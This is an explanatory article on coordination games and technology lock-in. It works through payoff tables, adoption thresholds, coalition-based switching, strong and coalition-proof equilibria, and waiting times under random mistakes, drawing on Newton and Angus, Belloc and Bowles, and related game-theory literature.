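# Coalitional switching in coordination games: how groups acting together move a population between technologies

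## Coordination games and the two ways to switch

In game theory, a coordination game is a situation in which each person does best by matching the people around them. Choosing which side of the road to drive on is the simplest case, and it hardly matters which side a country settles on. Many technology choices work the same way, except that one option is better. A messaging service or file format is more useful to someone when more of their contacts use it, so a population can stay on the worse option for a long time because anyone who switched first would switch alone. Most theory about how such populations change assumes that people decide one at a time. A smaller literature covers what happens when a few people can agree to switch together.

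Suppose six friends keep in touch through an old messaging app. A newer one has clearer calls and collects less data, and all six would rather have their conversations there. Installing it takes a minute, but anyone who switches alone has nobody to write to, so all six stay on the old app. Something close to this happened in January 2021, when a new WhatsApp privacy policy prompted millions of users to install rivals such as Signal and Telegram. According to Aarhus University's *Are we really free to choose how we communicate online?*, which describes research by Carla Griggio, Midas Nouwens and Clemens Klokmose, many people tried to leave WhatsApp and most failed. The researchers mainly blame network effects (the pull of the other users), along with differences in what the apps could do and a feeling of losing control over which contacts were on which app.

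The six friends can switch in two ways. Each can wait until enough of the others have switched and then follow, or they can agree over dinner to all switch the same evening.

### Payoffs

A is the new, better app and B is the old one. The version of the standard model in *Coalitions, tipping points and the speed of evolution* (Newton and Angus, 2013) starts with a single pair of people. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

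| | Other player on A | Other player on B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player on A** | α, α | 0, 0 |
| **Player on B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A match on B gives a payoff of 1, a match on A gives α, and a mismatch gives 0. The number α measures the advantage of the new technology, A, and is greater than 1. If α is 1.5, a conversation on the new app is worth 50% more than the same conversation on the old one.

People usually deal with more than one other person, so the model places the players in a network that shows who interacts with whom. Linked players are called neighbours. Each player picks one technology and uses it with every neighbour, and the player's payoff is the sum over those pairings. A player on B therefore earns 1 for each neighbour on B, and a player on A earns α for each neighbour on A.

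This simplifies a good deal by assuming that the app has no value to a lone user and that switching costs nothing. Newton and Angus acknowledge this and offer the model for settings where most of the benefit comes through other people and the direct cost of switching is low. One of their examples is academics who write papers together and must choose between TeX, a typesetting system, and a word processor such as Microsoft Word. Learning the other program is less of a nuisance than having a co-author who can't open the file.

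The assumption that a mismatch pays zero is less restrictive than it looks. Suppose a regulator makes the two apps interoperable, so that messages between them get through and a mismatch pays c, which is less than 1. Subtracting c from every payoff changes no one's preferences, because a player gets at least c from each neighbour with either app. Dividing by 1 − c then brings the match on B back to 1. This gives the original table with a new advantage of (α − c)/(1 − c), which is larger than α. With α = 1.5 and c = 0.5, the new advantage is 2. Interoperability therefore has the same effect as a better product, as Newton and Angus point out in a footnote.

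### Switching alone

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff if no one else changes theirs. A Nash equilibrium is a state in which every player's choice is a best response, so nobody can gain by changing alone.

"All on B" is an equilibrium. Each of the six friends has five neighbours on B and earns 5, while a friend who moved to A alone would earn α × 0 = 0. "All on A" is also an equilibrium, since each friend earns 5α and would earn nothing by moving back alone. Everyone prefers "all on A", where they earn α times as much, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't distinguish between the two states.

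A mix of A and B can also be stable. Suppose ten people form two circles of five, and each person knows the other four in their own circle and one person in the other. One circle uses A, the other uses B, and α = 1.5. Someone in the B circle earns 4 and would earn 1.5 by switching, while someone in the A circle earns 6 and would earn 1 by switching, so nobody switches alone. *Cascading Behavior in Networks*, a textbook chapter (Easley and Kleinberg, 2010), gives the familiar example of certain industries that run heavily on Apple computers while most of the world runs on Windows, because the people in them mostly deal with one another.

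How many neighbours have to be on A before switching alone pays? Say a player has d neighbours and m of them use A. Choosing A pays αm and choosing B pays d − m, so A is at least as good when αm ≥ d − m. Collecting the m terms gives m(1 + α) ≥ d, or

m/d ≥ 1/(1 + α).

The right-hand side is the adoption threshold, the share of a player's neighbours who must use A before switching alone pays. (Easley and Kleinberg write the two match payoffs as a and b and get b/(a + b), which is the same thing with α = a/b.) For a player with five neighbours and α = 1.5 the threshold is 1/2.5, or two fifths, and the sums look like this:

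| Neighbours on A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing A pays | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Choosing B pays | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two neighbours out of five is exactly the threshold, so the player is indifferent. Easley and Kleinberg break the tie in favour of A, while Newton and Angus exclude the values of α that can produce ties. The difference matters little, because two neighbours are enough when α is even slightly above 1.5.

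Since α is above 1, the threshold is always below one half, so a player will join the new technology while most neighbours are still on the old one. The player switches once a third of neighbours have adopted it if α = 2, or a fifth if α = 4. No value of α can bring in the first user, because the new technology pays nothing when no neighbours use it. Reich (2026), in *The Architecture of Social Networks and the Diffusion of Innovations*, works with the threshold directly, calls it Q, and lets it take any value from 0 to 1. This range includes technologies that are hardly worth having until nearly all of one's contacts have them, which the basic game excludes.

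Once somebody has adopted a technology, individual switching can spread it widely or stall. Easley and Kleinberg work through a network of 17 people with α = 1.5 in which two people use A from the outset. Five more switch over three rounds, and then the spread stops because each of the remaining ten has too few neighbours among the seven. If the makers of A improve it so that α rises to 2, the threshold drops to a third and A reaches all 17. They could instead leave A as it is and persuade one more person to switch. Converting either of two particular people still on B leads a whole region of the network to switch, but converting either of two others in the same region has no further effect.

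The players in these calculations are short-sighted, as Easley and Kleinberg note. Each responds to what the neighbours are doing now and does not try to guess what they will do next. The theory also doesn't explain why the first two users adopt A; they simply believe in it. In Newton and Angus's model, lone pioneers appear because players occasionally choose at random by mistake, a common assumption in this literature. Players in Reich's model make no such mistakes, and only a group that decides to switch together can start the process.

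### Switching together

A coalition is a set of players who can change their choices together in one step. A joint switch is a simultaneous change by a coalition that leaves no member worse off. If all six friends move together, each one's payoff goes from 5 to 5α, so the move is a joint switch for any α above 1. With α = 1.5, three of the six could not make a joint switch without the others, because each would drop from 5 to 3. In general, whether a coalition can make a joint switch depends on how its members' links divide between the coalition and everyone else.

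Under this definition, a coalition can make any joint switch that leaves none of its members worse off. Some members may gain nothing, and the switch need not be the best one available. Newton and Angus say that a stricter rule would complicate their definitions without changing the results. Most important for what follows, a joint switch can go in either direction. A few people who have taken up A among neighbours who mostly use B can agree to go back to B if none of them loses by it. A strong equilibrium is a state that no coalition of any size can leave with a gain for every member, which is a much more demanding standard than Nash equilibrium.

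Newton and Angus allow only connected groups to form coalitions, meaning that any two members must be joined by a chain of links that runs entirely through members of the group. If Ben is a neighbour of both Ann and Cat, who don't know each other, then all three can form a coalition, and so can Ann and Ben, but Ann and Cat cannot do so without Ben. Newton and Angus reason that people whose choices affect each other's payoffs usually talk to each other, so the reasons for drawing a link between two people are also reasons to think they could agree on something. They add that a network is not itself a coalition. A network makes agreement possible, but plenty of people who are in touch never agree on any joint action.

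Reich instead represents influence and joint decisions separately. A network records whose adoption matters to whom, and a list records which sets of people can decide together. Members of a listed set need not be neighbours in the network. Every subset of a listed set is also listed, so if Ann, Ben and Cat can decide together, Ann and Cat can as well. This arrangement is more flexible and suits cases such as the sanitation campaigns Reich describes, where an outside organisation brings neighbouring households together so that they can all agree to build latrines.

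For a single joint switch, the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Ann's payoff does not depend on what Cat does, so switching together benefits them both only if each would benefit from switching alone. More generally, if a group consists of pieces with no links between them and the whole group can switch without loss, so can each piece. The advantage of switching together comes entirely from links within the group, so considering only connected groups rules out very little that could have mattered. Reich's list can be much more restrictive, since it may leave out groups whose members know each other well but never make decisions together.

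The model does need a limit on coalition size. If everybody in the population could meet and agree, there would be no problem to study, because all of them gain from moving to A together. Newton and Angus therefore let coalitions have at most k members. They justify the limit on the grounds that communication gets harder as more people have to agree. They mention that one could instead limit how far apart members may be in the network, but they prefer to limit the number of members. With k = 1, people can only switch individually, and the model reduces to the one in the previous section. The interesting values of k run from 2 to well below the size of the population, and cover groups such as couples, project teams and a class of school friends. *Agency, potential and contagion* (Newton and Sercombe, 2020) uses the term "collective agency" for the same idea, that sets of players decide together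 whether to change what they do, and contrasts it with individual agency.

### Lock-in

A population is locked in when it stays on a technology although everyone would gain if all changed. In everyday speech, "locked in" also describes, for instance, customers who must pay a company to leave. The basic game has no exit fee, and each of the six friends stays on the old app only because the other five use it.

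Belloc and Bowles (2013), in *The Persistence of Inferior Cultural-Institutional Conventions*, describe the mechanism for institutions. Their players are two classes, such as employers, who choose between two kinds of contract, and employees, who choose between two social norms. The payoffs have the same shape as in the table above: one matching pair is better for both sides than the other, and a mismatch gives both sides nothing. Belloc and Bowles show that a bad institution can last without an elite organised well enough to protect its share, though they don't deny that such elites, which many explanations appeal to, can keep one in place. It can also last because conforming is everyone's best response when everyone else conforms, and people are not organised to switch together.

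That diagnosis seems to suggest letting people organise, if only in small groups, as a remedy. The literature is divided on whether the ability to switch in groups ends lock-in or can strengthen it. A group can cross a threshold that none of its members could cross alone, but it can also agree to switch back.

Belloc and Bowles hold that acting in groups speeds the move to a better arrangement, because fewer separate decisions are needed to start it. Newton and Angus (2015), in the journal version of *Coalitions, tipping points and the speed of evolution*, treat this as a conjecture to test and argue that small groups, each acting in its own members' interest, can also keep a population on the old technology. In the third view, which Reich develops most fully, the effect of group action depends on the pattern of links between people and on how many of a person's contacts must adopt the technology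 before it is worth having.

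## When a joint switch pays and when it holds

Start from a population that is entirely on B, where a player with d neighbours earns d. A coalition moves to A, and it includes the player and s of the player's neighbours. The player now matches those s neighbours and nobody else, so the payoff becomes αs. The move leaves the player no worse off if αs ≥ d, or

s/d ≥ 1/α.

Every member of the coalition has to pass this test. Each needs two thirds of their neighbours inside the group when α = 1.5, and half when α = 2. Someone who switches alone later needs a smaller share of neighbours to have already switched. This adoption threshold is 1/(1 + α), which is two fifths when α = 1.5 and one third when α = 2.

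The reason is the number of matches on B that a player gives up by switching. A late adopter with m neighbours on A has already lost those m matches and gives up only the remaining d − m. Someone who moves with the first group gives up all d, including the matches with others in the group. For example, if Ann and Ben both use the old app, switching together raises the value of their link from 1 to α. If Ben is already on the new app, Ann's switch raises it from 0 to α.

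One formula covers both cases. Suppose m of a player's neighbours already use A and another s will switch at the same moment as the player. Staying on B pays d − m and switching pays α(m + s), so switching is at least as good when

(1 + α)m + αs ≥ d.

A neighbour who has already adopted counts for 1 + α, and a partner in the switch counts for α. With α = 1.5, three neighbours who have adopted count as much as five partners. Setting s = 0 (no partners) gives the adoption threshold, and setting m = 0 (no neighbours who have adopted) gives the condition for a first group to switch.

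A group's size is a poor guide to whether it can pass the test. In the two circles of five from the previous section, each person has four neighbours inside the circle and one outside, so a circle can switch whenever α is at least 1.25. This would still be true with a thousand such circles. But if 1,000 people were all linked to one another, a group would need at least 801 members to switch at α = 1.25.

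The test also rules out some groups that would gain in total. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat are all linked to one another, Ann has two more neighbours who use B, and α = 1.5. If all three switch, Ben and Cat each go from 2 to 3, but Ann drops from 4 to 3. She won't agree, and without her the other two would drop from 2 to 1.5. If Ben and Cat could each give Ann half a unit, nobody would lose. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) measures a coalition's incentive to move by its average gain, assuming that members can share the gains afterwards. That assumption suits firms choosing a common standard better than friends choosing an app, and the models of technology choice discussed here leave compensation out.

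### Ten players, all linked

With ten players, each linked to the other nine, and α = 1.7, everyone earns 9 when all use B and 15.3 when all use A. The table shows what a single player earns by keeping their technology or by switching alone, for different numbers of players on A.

| Players on A | A user stays | A user goes back alone | B user stays | B user joins alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 | 7 | 6 | 5.1 |
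| 4 | 5.1 | 6 | 5 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 5 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 8.5 | 4 | 3 | 10.2 |
| 7 | 10.2 | 3 | 2 | 11.9 |

When four players are on A, a B user would gain by joining them, earning 6.8 instead of 5. Each of the four would also gain by returning to B, earning 6 instead of 5.1. All ten players therefore want to switch, and the outcome depends on who gets the chance first. If a B user moves first, A has five users and adoption keeps growing. If an A user moves first, the remaining three return to B one at a time.

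A group of five is the smallest that no single member wants to leave. It would not form voluntarily from all-B, because each member's payoff would fall from 9 to 6.8. If players only decide alone, it takes four mistakes to start the switch. The next table gives the payoffs for groups that move together from all-B.

| Size of group | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each member after switching | 5.1 | 6.8 | 8.5 | 10.2 | 11.9 |

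Seven is the smallest group whose members gain immediately by switching together, getting 10.2 each instead of 9. If six switched, each would lose only half a unit and soon recover it, because the other four would follow and everyone would end up with 15.3. Six people who could see that far ahead would accept the loss, but the players in this model look only at the next step, so they refuse. The threshold of seven depends heavily on this assumption.

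When the seven switch, the three players left behind each fall from 9 to 2, and the total payoff drops from 90 to 77.4. The total recovers as soon as the three switch too.

The same arithmetic applies to switching back. If several players on A returned to B together, each would match the players who never left B and the others who returned.

| Players on A | Staying pays | 1 returns | 2 return | 3 return | 4 return | 5 return | 6 return | 7 return |
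|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.8 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | – | – |
| 6 | 8.5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | – |
| 7 | 10.2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

With five adopters, one or two can't gain by returning, but three can, because each would get 7 instead of 6.8. With six adopters, returning benefits them only if all six do it together, which gives each 9 instead of 8.5. With seven, no group can gain, because each adopter gets 10.2 by staying and would get only 9 if all seven returned.

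The last row illustrates a general rule. A player with d neighbours can earn at most d on B, so anyone earning more than d on A has no reason to switch back, even as part of a group. When a coalition gains by leaving all-B, every member earns more on A than they ever could on B, so a joint switch that benefits its members immediately also lasts. The adoptions at risk are those that began some other way, for instance when a few people switched by mistake or out of conviction and then did better by staying than by switching back alone.

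How exposed such adopters are to switching back depends on the share of their neighbours who use A. Below 1/(1 + α), a player will switch back even when acting alone. Above 1/α, the player will not switch back even as part of a group. Between the two limits, the player stays when acting alone but may switch back with a group. For α = 1.7 the limits are 37% and 59%. The groups of five and six adopters in the example fall between them, since their members have 44% and 56% of their neighbours on A. The gap between the limits is 1/(α(1 + α)). It is close to one half when A is barely better than B, but only one twentieth when α = 4, so the ability to switch back together matters most when A is only slightly better.

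In the ten-player case, the risk that three of the five adopters return to B together is short-lived. Each of the five players still on B could earn 8.5 instead of 4 by joining the adopters, and once one of them does, the three no longer gain by returning. Newton and Angus prove that in a population where everyone is linked, coalitions never slow the move to A by an order of magnitude. On a lattice, where the outsiders may have no reason to follow, they find that pairs of adopters can reverse the first few switches to A.

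### If any group could form

In the ten-player game, all-B is stable against coalitions of up to six players but not against a coalition of seven, so it is 6-strong but not 7-strong. All-A is stable against coalitions of any size. More generally, all-A is the only strong equilibrium on any connected network with at least two players.

The proof has two steps. When everyone uses A, a player with d neighbours earns αd, the most that player can earn, so nobody can gain by joining a coalition that switches. In any other state, suppose all the players on B switch to A together. Each earned at most d before and earns αd afterwards, which is more than d because the network is connected and every player therefore has at least one neighbour. All the movers gain, so the original state was not a strong equilibrium.

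The result also holds if only connected groups can act, since separate clusters of B users can each switch without the others.

Lock-in therefore depends on the limit on coalition size, but that limit can be high. In the ten-player example, six players could coordinate freely and the population would still stay on B.

The mathematician Robert Aumann introduced the strong equilibrium in 1959 for games that the same people play repeatedly, with the long-run average as the payoff. *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann, 1960) specifies that when a coalition deviates, everyone outside it keeps the same strategies. Those strategies can include responses to what others did last time, so the coalition may be punished. Aumann's theorem states that the payoffs from strong equilibria of the repeated game are the same as those from "acceptable" outcomes of the single game, meaning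 outcomes where the players outside any coalition can prevent its members from all doing better.

Later work has mostly applied strong equilibrium to games played once, where nobody outside the coalition can respond and the concept is often too demanding. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players each earn 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 2 and the other player loses 1. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, but it isn't strong because both players would gain by switching to cooperation together, so the game has no strong equilibrium.

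### Agreements that nobody can enforce

Critics of strong equilibrium object that it assumes unlimited private communication. Any group, however large, can confer apart from the rest, agree on a plan and carry it out, and a state counts as stable only if it survives all such plans. Moreno and Wooders make the related objection that some of these plans would not hold. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agreement to cooperate would collapse as soon as either player reconsidered, so it is odd to let it count against mutual defection.

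Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, study players who can talk freely but can't make binding commitments, so any agreement has to be self-enforcing. They define self-enforcing changes starting with the smallest groups. Any change by a single player counts as self-enforcing. A change by a larger coalition counts only if no smaller group within it has a further self-enforcing change that makes its members better off. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no coalition can gain through a self-enforcing change. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is coalition-proof because only the pair could gain, by switching to cooperation together, and either player would then defect.

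In the basic game, all-A is the only coalition-proof equilibrium as well as the only strong one. Coalition-proofness is the weaker concept because it ignores joint moves that a smaller group within the coalition would then abandon. The joint move from B to A still counts, since it gives everyone the highest payoff they can get and leaves no smaller group with a reason to break the agreement. A population stuck on B may have no way to agree on the switch, but if it did agree, the agreement would hold without outside enforcement.

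In *Strongly Coalition-Proof Equilibria in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Milgrom and Roberts study games in which a higher choice by one player makes a higher choice more attractive to the others. They show that if every player's payoff also rises with the others' choices, the highest equilibrium is the only one that is strongly coalition-proof. If A is the higher choice, the first condition holds here but the second does not, because a player on B loses a match whenever a neighbour moves to A. The theorem therefore does not apply, but its conclusion still holds by the direct argument.

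Coalition-proof equilibria don't always exist either. Moreno and Wooders describe a game in which three people each show heads or tails. If all three faces match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise player 3 wins two pennies and the others lose one each. If player 3 settles on a face, players 1 and 2 can agree to show it. If all three choose at random and independently, players 1 and 2 do better by agreeing to show the same face. Moreno and Wooders find a stable outcome by allowing a wider range of agreements. Players 1 and 2 always show the same face, chosen at random, and player 3 also picks at random. Even then, some games have no stable agreement. Liu and colleagues trace the difficulty to players who belong to several coalitions with incompatible aims. They propose looking for the state that minimises the largest average gain available to any coalition.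 Such a state always exists, but it can be computationally very hard to find.

These definitions leave out how far communication can reach. *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz, 2026) models this for a choice between two equally good options. People can exchange messages only with those within a certain number of links, so distant parts of a large network choose independently and some neighbours are bound to mismatch. Nearly everyone can still match their neighbours if the network divides into communities that are small enough for messages to span and have few links between them, because each community can follow a leader. Otherwise, no way of using the messages gets close to full coordination. This holds even if everyone does as they are told, so local talk can fail for reasons unrelated to incentives.

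### When people have different options

The basic game gives everybody the same two choices. In practice, a person's phone may not run one of the apps, or their employer may forbid it. *Coordination Games on Graphs* (Apt, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2015) studies a version in which each player has their own list of options, and the payoff is the number of neighbours who choose the same one. All options are equally good, so there is no α. A joint switch counts as profitable only if every member strictly gains.

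Some games in this version have no equilibrium that is stable when even small groups can switch together. In one of their examples, six players sit at the corners of an octahedron (two square pyramids joined at the base), with links along its edges. Each can choose between two of the four options W, X, Y and Z: player 1 has W and Y, player 2 has X and Z, player 3 has W and Z, player 4 has W and X, player 5 has X and Y, and player 6 has Y and Z. Players 3 to 6 are each also linked to an extra player who has only one option and never moves. That option is W for player 3's neighbor, X for player 4's, Y for player 5's and Z for player 6's.

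If players 1, 3 and 4 start on W, players 2 and 6 on Z, and player 5 on Y, the following joint switches are possible, one after the other.

| Step | Players who switch | They all choose | Their payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 5 | X | 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 1 to 2 |
| 2 | 1, 5, 6 | Y | 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 1 to 2 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 6 | Z | 1 to 2, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 4 | W | 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 1 to 2 |

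After the fourth step everyone is back where they started, so the cycle can repeat forever. Each player has moved twice and gained both times, but lost those gains as former partners left for other groups. Apt and colleagues show that in every state of this game, some group of at most three players can gain by switching, so no starting point leads to a stable state. They also construct an eight-player game with a state that is stable against groups of up to four, but none that is stable against groups of up to five.

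Such circles can occur only if a coalition contains a closed loop of links that all go from unmatched to matched in the switch. Players 2, 4 and 5 form such a loop in the first step. Apt and colleagues prove that every other profitable joint switch raises the population's total payoff. One or two players can't form a loop, so their profitable switches always raise the total. The total can't rise forever, so every chain of such switches ends, and an equilibrium that no pair can improve on always exists. The same argument applies to groups of any size on a network without closed loops.

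The argument also covers groups of any size when there are only two options. If two members of a coalition both change, a link between them matches afterwards exactly when it matched before. No loop can therefore go from mismatched to matched, so every chain of profitable joint switches ends in a strong equilibrium.

That proof relies on the two options being equally good. When A is better than B, a coalition can gain while the total falls, as happened when seven of the ten players left the other three behind. Another argument from the same paper still works when everyone is linked. If all the payoffs are listed from highest to lowest, the first entry that a joint switch changes always increases, because anyone who loses a match had a partner who earned the same and has just moved to something better. In the ten-player game, every sequence of joint switches in which all the movers gain therefore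 ends. It ends at all-A if coalitions can be any size, but may end at either all-A or all-B if they can have at most six members.

On other networks, a chain of switches in the basic game can always end, because all-A is a strong equilibrium and the remaining B users can reach it in one step if they can act together. Apt and colleagues fix their eight-player game in the same way, by adding one option that is open to everybody. Everyone choosing that option is a strong equilibrium, and the whole population can reach it from any state in a single move. Other moves can still lead to cycles.

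They also show that with n players, the best possible total payoff is at most 2(n − 1)/(k − 1) times the total in any state that is stable against groups of up to k. For ten players, this bound is 18 with pairs, 6 with groups of up to four and 2 with no limit on group size. These are worst cases over all networks and lists of options, and they apply only where a stable state exists. Even with unlimited groups, a population whose members have different options can end up with half the matches it might have had, though in the basic game unlimited groups always reach the best outcome.

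Links can also run one way, as when a small supplier has to follow a large customer's format and the customer doesn't care what the supplier uses. *Coordination Games on Directed Graphs* (Apt, Simon and Wojtczak, 2016) shows that with one-way links, even individual switching may never settle. Suppose at least three people form a ring in which each cares only about matching the person before them. One person uses the first of two options and everyone else uses the second. The next person in the ring switches to the first option, and the person who started with it then switches to the second to match the person before them. The first option has moved one place along, and it can circle the ring indefinitely. With only two options, some sequence of joint switches still leads to a strong equilibrium from any starting point, so the circling depends on who moves when. With more options there may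 be no Nash equilibrium.

People may also prefer one option for its own sake. In *Approximate Equilibrium and Incentivizing Social Coordination*, Anshelevich and Sekar (2018) add a personal value for each option to the value of matching others, and let the two sides of a link benefit unequally. In one example, several firms choose where to locate, and each gets one unit from being in its favourite place and one more for every other firm in the same area. They would all do best together, yet each sitting alone in its favourite place is a Nash equilibrium, because a firm that moves to join one other loses as much as it gains. A strong equilibrium always exists in their model with two options, but may not with three or more. However, there is always a state in which no coalition can more than double every member's payoff. Anshelevich and Sekar interpret such a state as stable if people have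 some inertia or a switching cost, which the basic game sets at zero.

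## The view that groups speed the move to a better technology

The ten players of the previous section, all linked and all on B, never switch if each always takes the best response. Theorists make switching possible by adding mistakes. A player who is reconsidering usually takes the best response, but with a small probability ε picks one of the two technologies at random. These mistakes can include deliberate choices, since people can have reasons unrelated to payoffs for breaking with the majority.

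The case for groups starts from how long a population has to wait for enough of these mistakes.

### Waiting for mistakes

With α = 1.7, individuals leave B only if four of them switch to A by mistake before the early ones switch back. Each extra mistake required multiplies the probability by roughly ε, so the waiting time (the expected number of periods until a population that starts on B is all on A) grows like 1/ε⁴ as ε falls.

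Suppose one player, chosen at random, reconsiders in each period. The waiting time is about 5,100 periods when ε = 0.1 and about 33 million when ε = 0.01. When mistakes are ten times rarer, the wait is about 6,500 times as long, and this factor approaches 10,000 as ε shrinks further.

Returning from all-A to all-B takes six mistakes, because five A users are enough to keep one another on A. A move from all-A to all-B is therefore much less likely than the reverse. In the long run with ε = 0.01, the population spends about 40,000 periods entirely on A for each period entirely on B. As ε approaches zero, so does the share of time spent on B. A state is stochastically stable if its share of time does not vanish as ε approaches zero, so all-A is the only stochastically stable state here.

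Foster and Young proposed this way of choosing between equilibria in 1990, and two later papers took it further. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) study a finite population in which successful strategies spread and mutations never stop, and find that the mutations eliminate most of the equilibria in the long run. In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) studies players who know only some of what others have done recently and sometimes make mistakes. When mistakes are very rare, these players typically end up playing one equilibrium almost all the time.

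In games with two options, the favoured equilibrium is the risk-dominant one, meaning the option with the higher expected payoff when a neighbour is thought equally likely to choose either. In the basic game, A's expected payoff is then α/2 per neighbour and B's is 1/2, so A is risk-dominant whenever it is better. *Building Stable Conventions* reports that everyone choosing the risk-dominant option is stochastically stable on every network, which had been a long-standing question.

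So the theory predicts that A eventually wins. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, objected that this may take too long to matter. When everybody deals with everybody, the number of mistakes needed for a switch to A rises with the population. At α = 1.7, ten players need four mistakes and a hundred need 37. Ellison concluded that in large populations of this kind, what people do depends largely on history. Montanari and Saberi (2010), in *The spread of innovations in social networks*, put the result more sharply. They say the wait grows exponentially with the number of players and, for practical purposes, is longer than anyone's lifetime.

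Ellison also showed that the wait can be fairly short when people deal only with those near them. On a ring where each player has one neighbour on either side, a player who moves to A by mistake leaves each neighbour with half their contacts on A, which is above the adoption threshold for any α greater than 1. The neighbours can switch, then their neighbours, and so on, so one mistake is enough to move a ring of any length to A.

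Newton and Angus point out that how bad a long wait is depends on how much time a period represents. The 33 million periods above come to 63 years if somebody reconsiders every minute and about 90,000 years if somebody does so once a day. It also matters whether the theorist holds ε fixed or lets it shrink to zero. More recent results are more favorable to the theory than Ellison's. In *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019) prove an upper limit, the same for every network, on the expected wait until a given share of the population has adopted.

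### Fewer independent decisions

Belloc and Bowles accept that waits can be extremely long and argue that groups shorten them. Their model has two classes of z people each, and in every period each person meets a random member of the other class. One illustration is an idealised contrast between two car makers. At Volkswagen, managers share control with a works council and the workforce is cooperative. At Fiat, managers give orders from the top and the workforce is hostile. Both arrangements are stable, because Volkswagen's workers would gain nothing by turning hostile and Fiat's owners would do even worse by sharing control with a hostile workforce. The Volkswagen arrangement is better for both sides, so it corresponds to A.

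An employee switches to A once the expected share of employers on A reaches the adoption threshold, 1/(1 + α). If that share of employers moves to A in one period, all the employees follow, and then the remaining employers. Either class can start the process. Enough people must switch in the same period, because people respond only to what happened in the previous period, and an attempt that falls short has no lasting effect.

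Let m be the number of deviators needed in a class of z people, and σ the probability that any one of them deviates in a given period. If people deviate independently, the probability of exactly m deviators is

P = C(z, m) · σᵐ · (1 − σ)ᶻ⁻ᵐ,

where C(z, m) is the number of ways to choose m people out of z. The waiting time is roughly 1/P if only one class can start the change. If both can, it is 1/(P₁ + P₂ − P₁P₂), with a P for each class.

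In Belloc and Bowles's model, people are less likely to deviate the more payoff they would give up by doing so. The probability of deviating is σ = 1/(1 + e^(βΔ)), where Δ is the payoff given up and β measures how closely people follow their payoffs. When β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows the probability of deviating approaches zero.

In a class of 20 people with a threshold of 30% (an α of about 2.33) and a σ of 0.05, six people must deviate. There are 38,760 ways to choose them, so the probability that exactly six deviate in a given period is 38,760 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.0003, and the wait is about 3,400 periods. Each of the other rows below changes one thing about this case.

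| Case | Deviators needed | Waiting time in periods |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 of 20 people | 3,400 |
| α rises to 3 | 5 of 20 people | 450 |
| The class has only 10 members | 3 of 10 people | 95 |
| Every match pays twice as much | 6 of 20 people | 60 billion |
| Firms of five act as one | 2 of 4 firms | 74 |

In the fourth row, σ falls from 0.05 to under 0.003 even though the threshold doesn't change, because doubling the payoffs from both A and B also doubles what a deviator loses. Belloc and Bowles conclude from this that opening a country to trade can delay the move to something better, because trade raises the payoff from every well-matched pair, including the inferior one.

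The third row shows why, in their model, a small elite sets off most changes when the classes differ in size. The elite doesn't need a special talent for organising, because three members out of ten are far more likely to deviate by accident than six out of twenty.

The last row illustrates the argument for groups. There, the 20 employees work in four firms of five, and the people in a firm always move together. The class needs six deviators, so two firms must deviate, which happens with probability 6 × 0.05² × 0.95², or about 0.0135. The wait drops from 3,400 periods to 74. Belloc and Bowles describe this as reducing the effective population from the number of people to the number of groups that decide separately. They have in mind societies in which, if one brother departs from custom, his siblings do too.

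This calculation assumes that a firm of five deviates as often as a single person does. If firms deviated with probability 0.01 instead of 0.05, the wait would be about 1,700 periods, still half as long as when individuals deviate alone. Firms slow the move only if they deviate with probability below about 0.007, one seventh of the individual rate. If a firm moved only when all five members had independently decided to, the wait would be about 1.7 trillion periods, because the class would need ten willing people making up two whole firms, instead of six willing people.

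It isn't obvious which rate is right. One persuasive colleague may get a whole team to switch, or one nervous colleague may keep it from switching. Belloc and Bowles point out that strikes and protests cluster in time and place, which is good evidence that people do not deviate independently but weaker evidence on whether a workplace moves as often as a person would.

The groups in this model also gain nothing by moving together. An employee's payoff depends on the employer they meet, so five colleagues who switch at the same time all lose, just as each would have alone. Groups speed up the move only because fewer independent accidents are needed. By contrast, six friends who change their messaging app together benefit from doing so because they are one another's contacts.

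Belloc and Bowles acknowledge that the deviations behind real institutional change are collective and intentional, and that treating them as mutations can't fully explain them. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017), in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, partly address this by letting people reject a convention partly on purpose and letting the classes differ in size. In their theory, unequal and inefficient practices can still last for long periods without support from formal institutions, so adding intention doesn't by itself remove lock-in.

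### Mistakes that a group makes unnecessary

In Newton and Angus's model, groups can switch together for their own benefit. Each period, one coalition within the size limit gets the chance to switch, and each member then errs independently with probability ε. A coalition can have one member, so individuals can also switch alone.

In the ten-player game with α = 1.7, the number of mistakes needed to leave all-B falls as the size limit rises.

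| Size limit (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes needed | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Waiting time grows like | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε³ | 1/ε³ | 1/ε² | 1/ε | 1/ε | does not grow |

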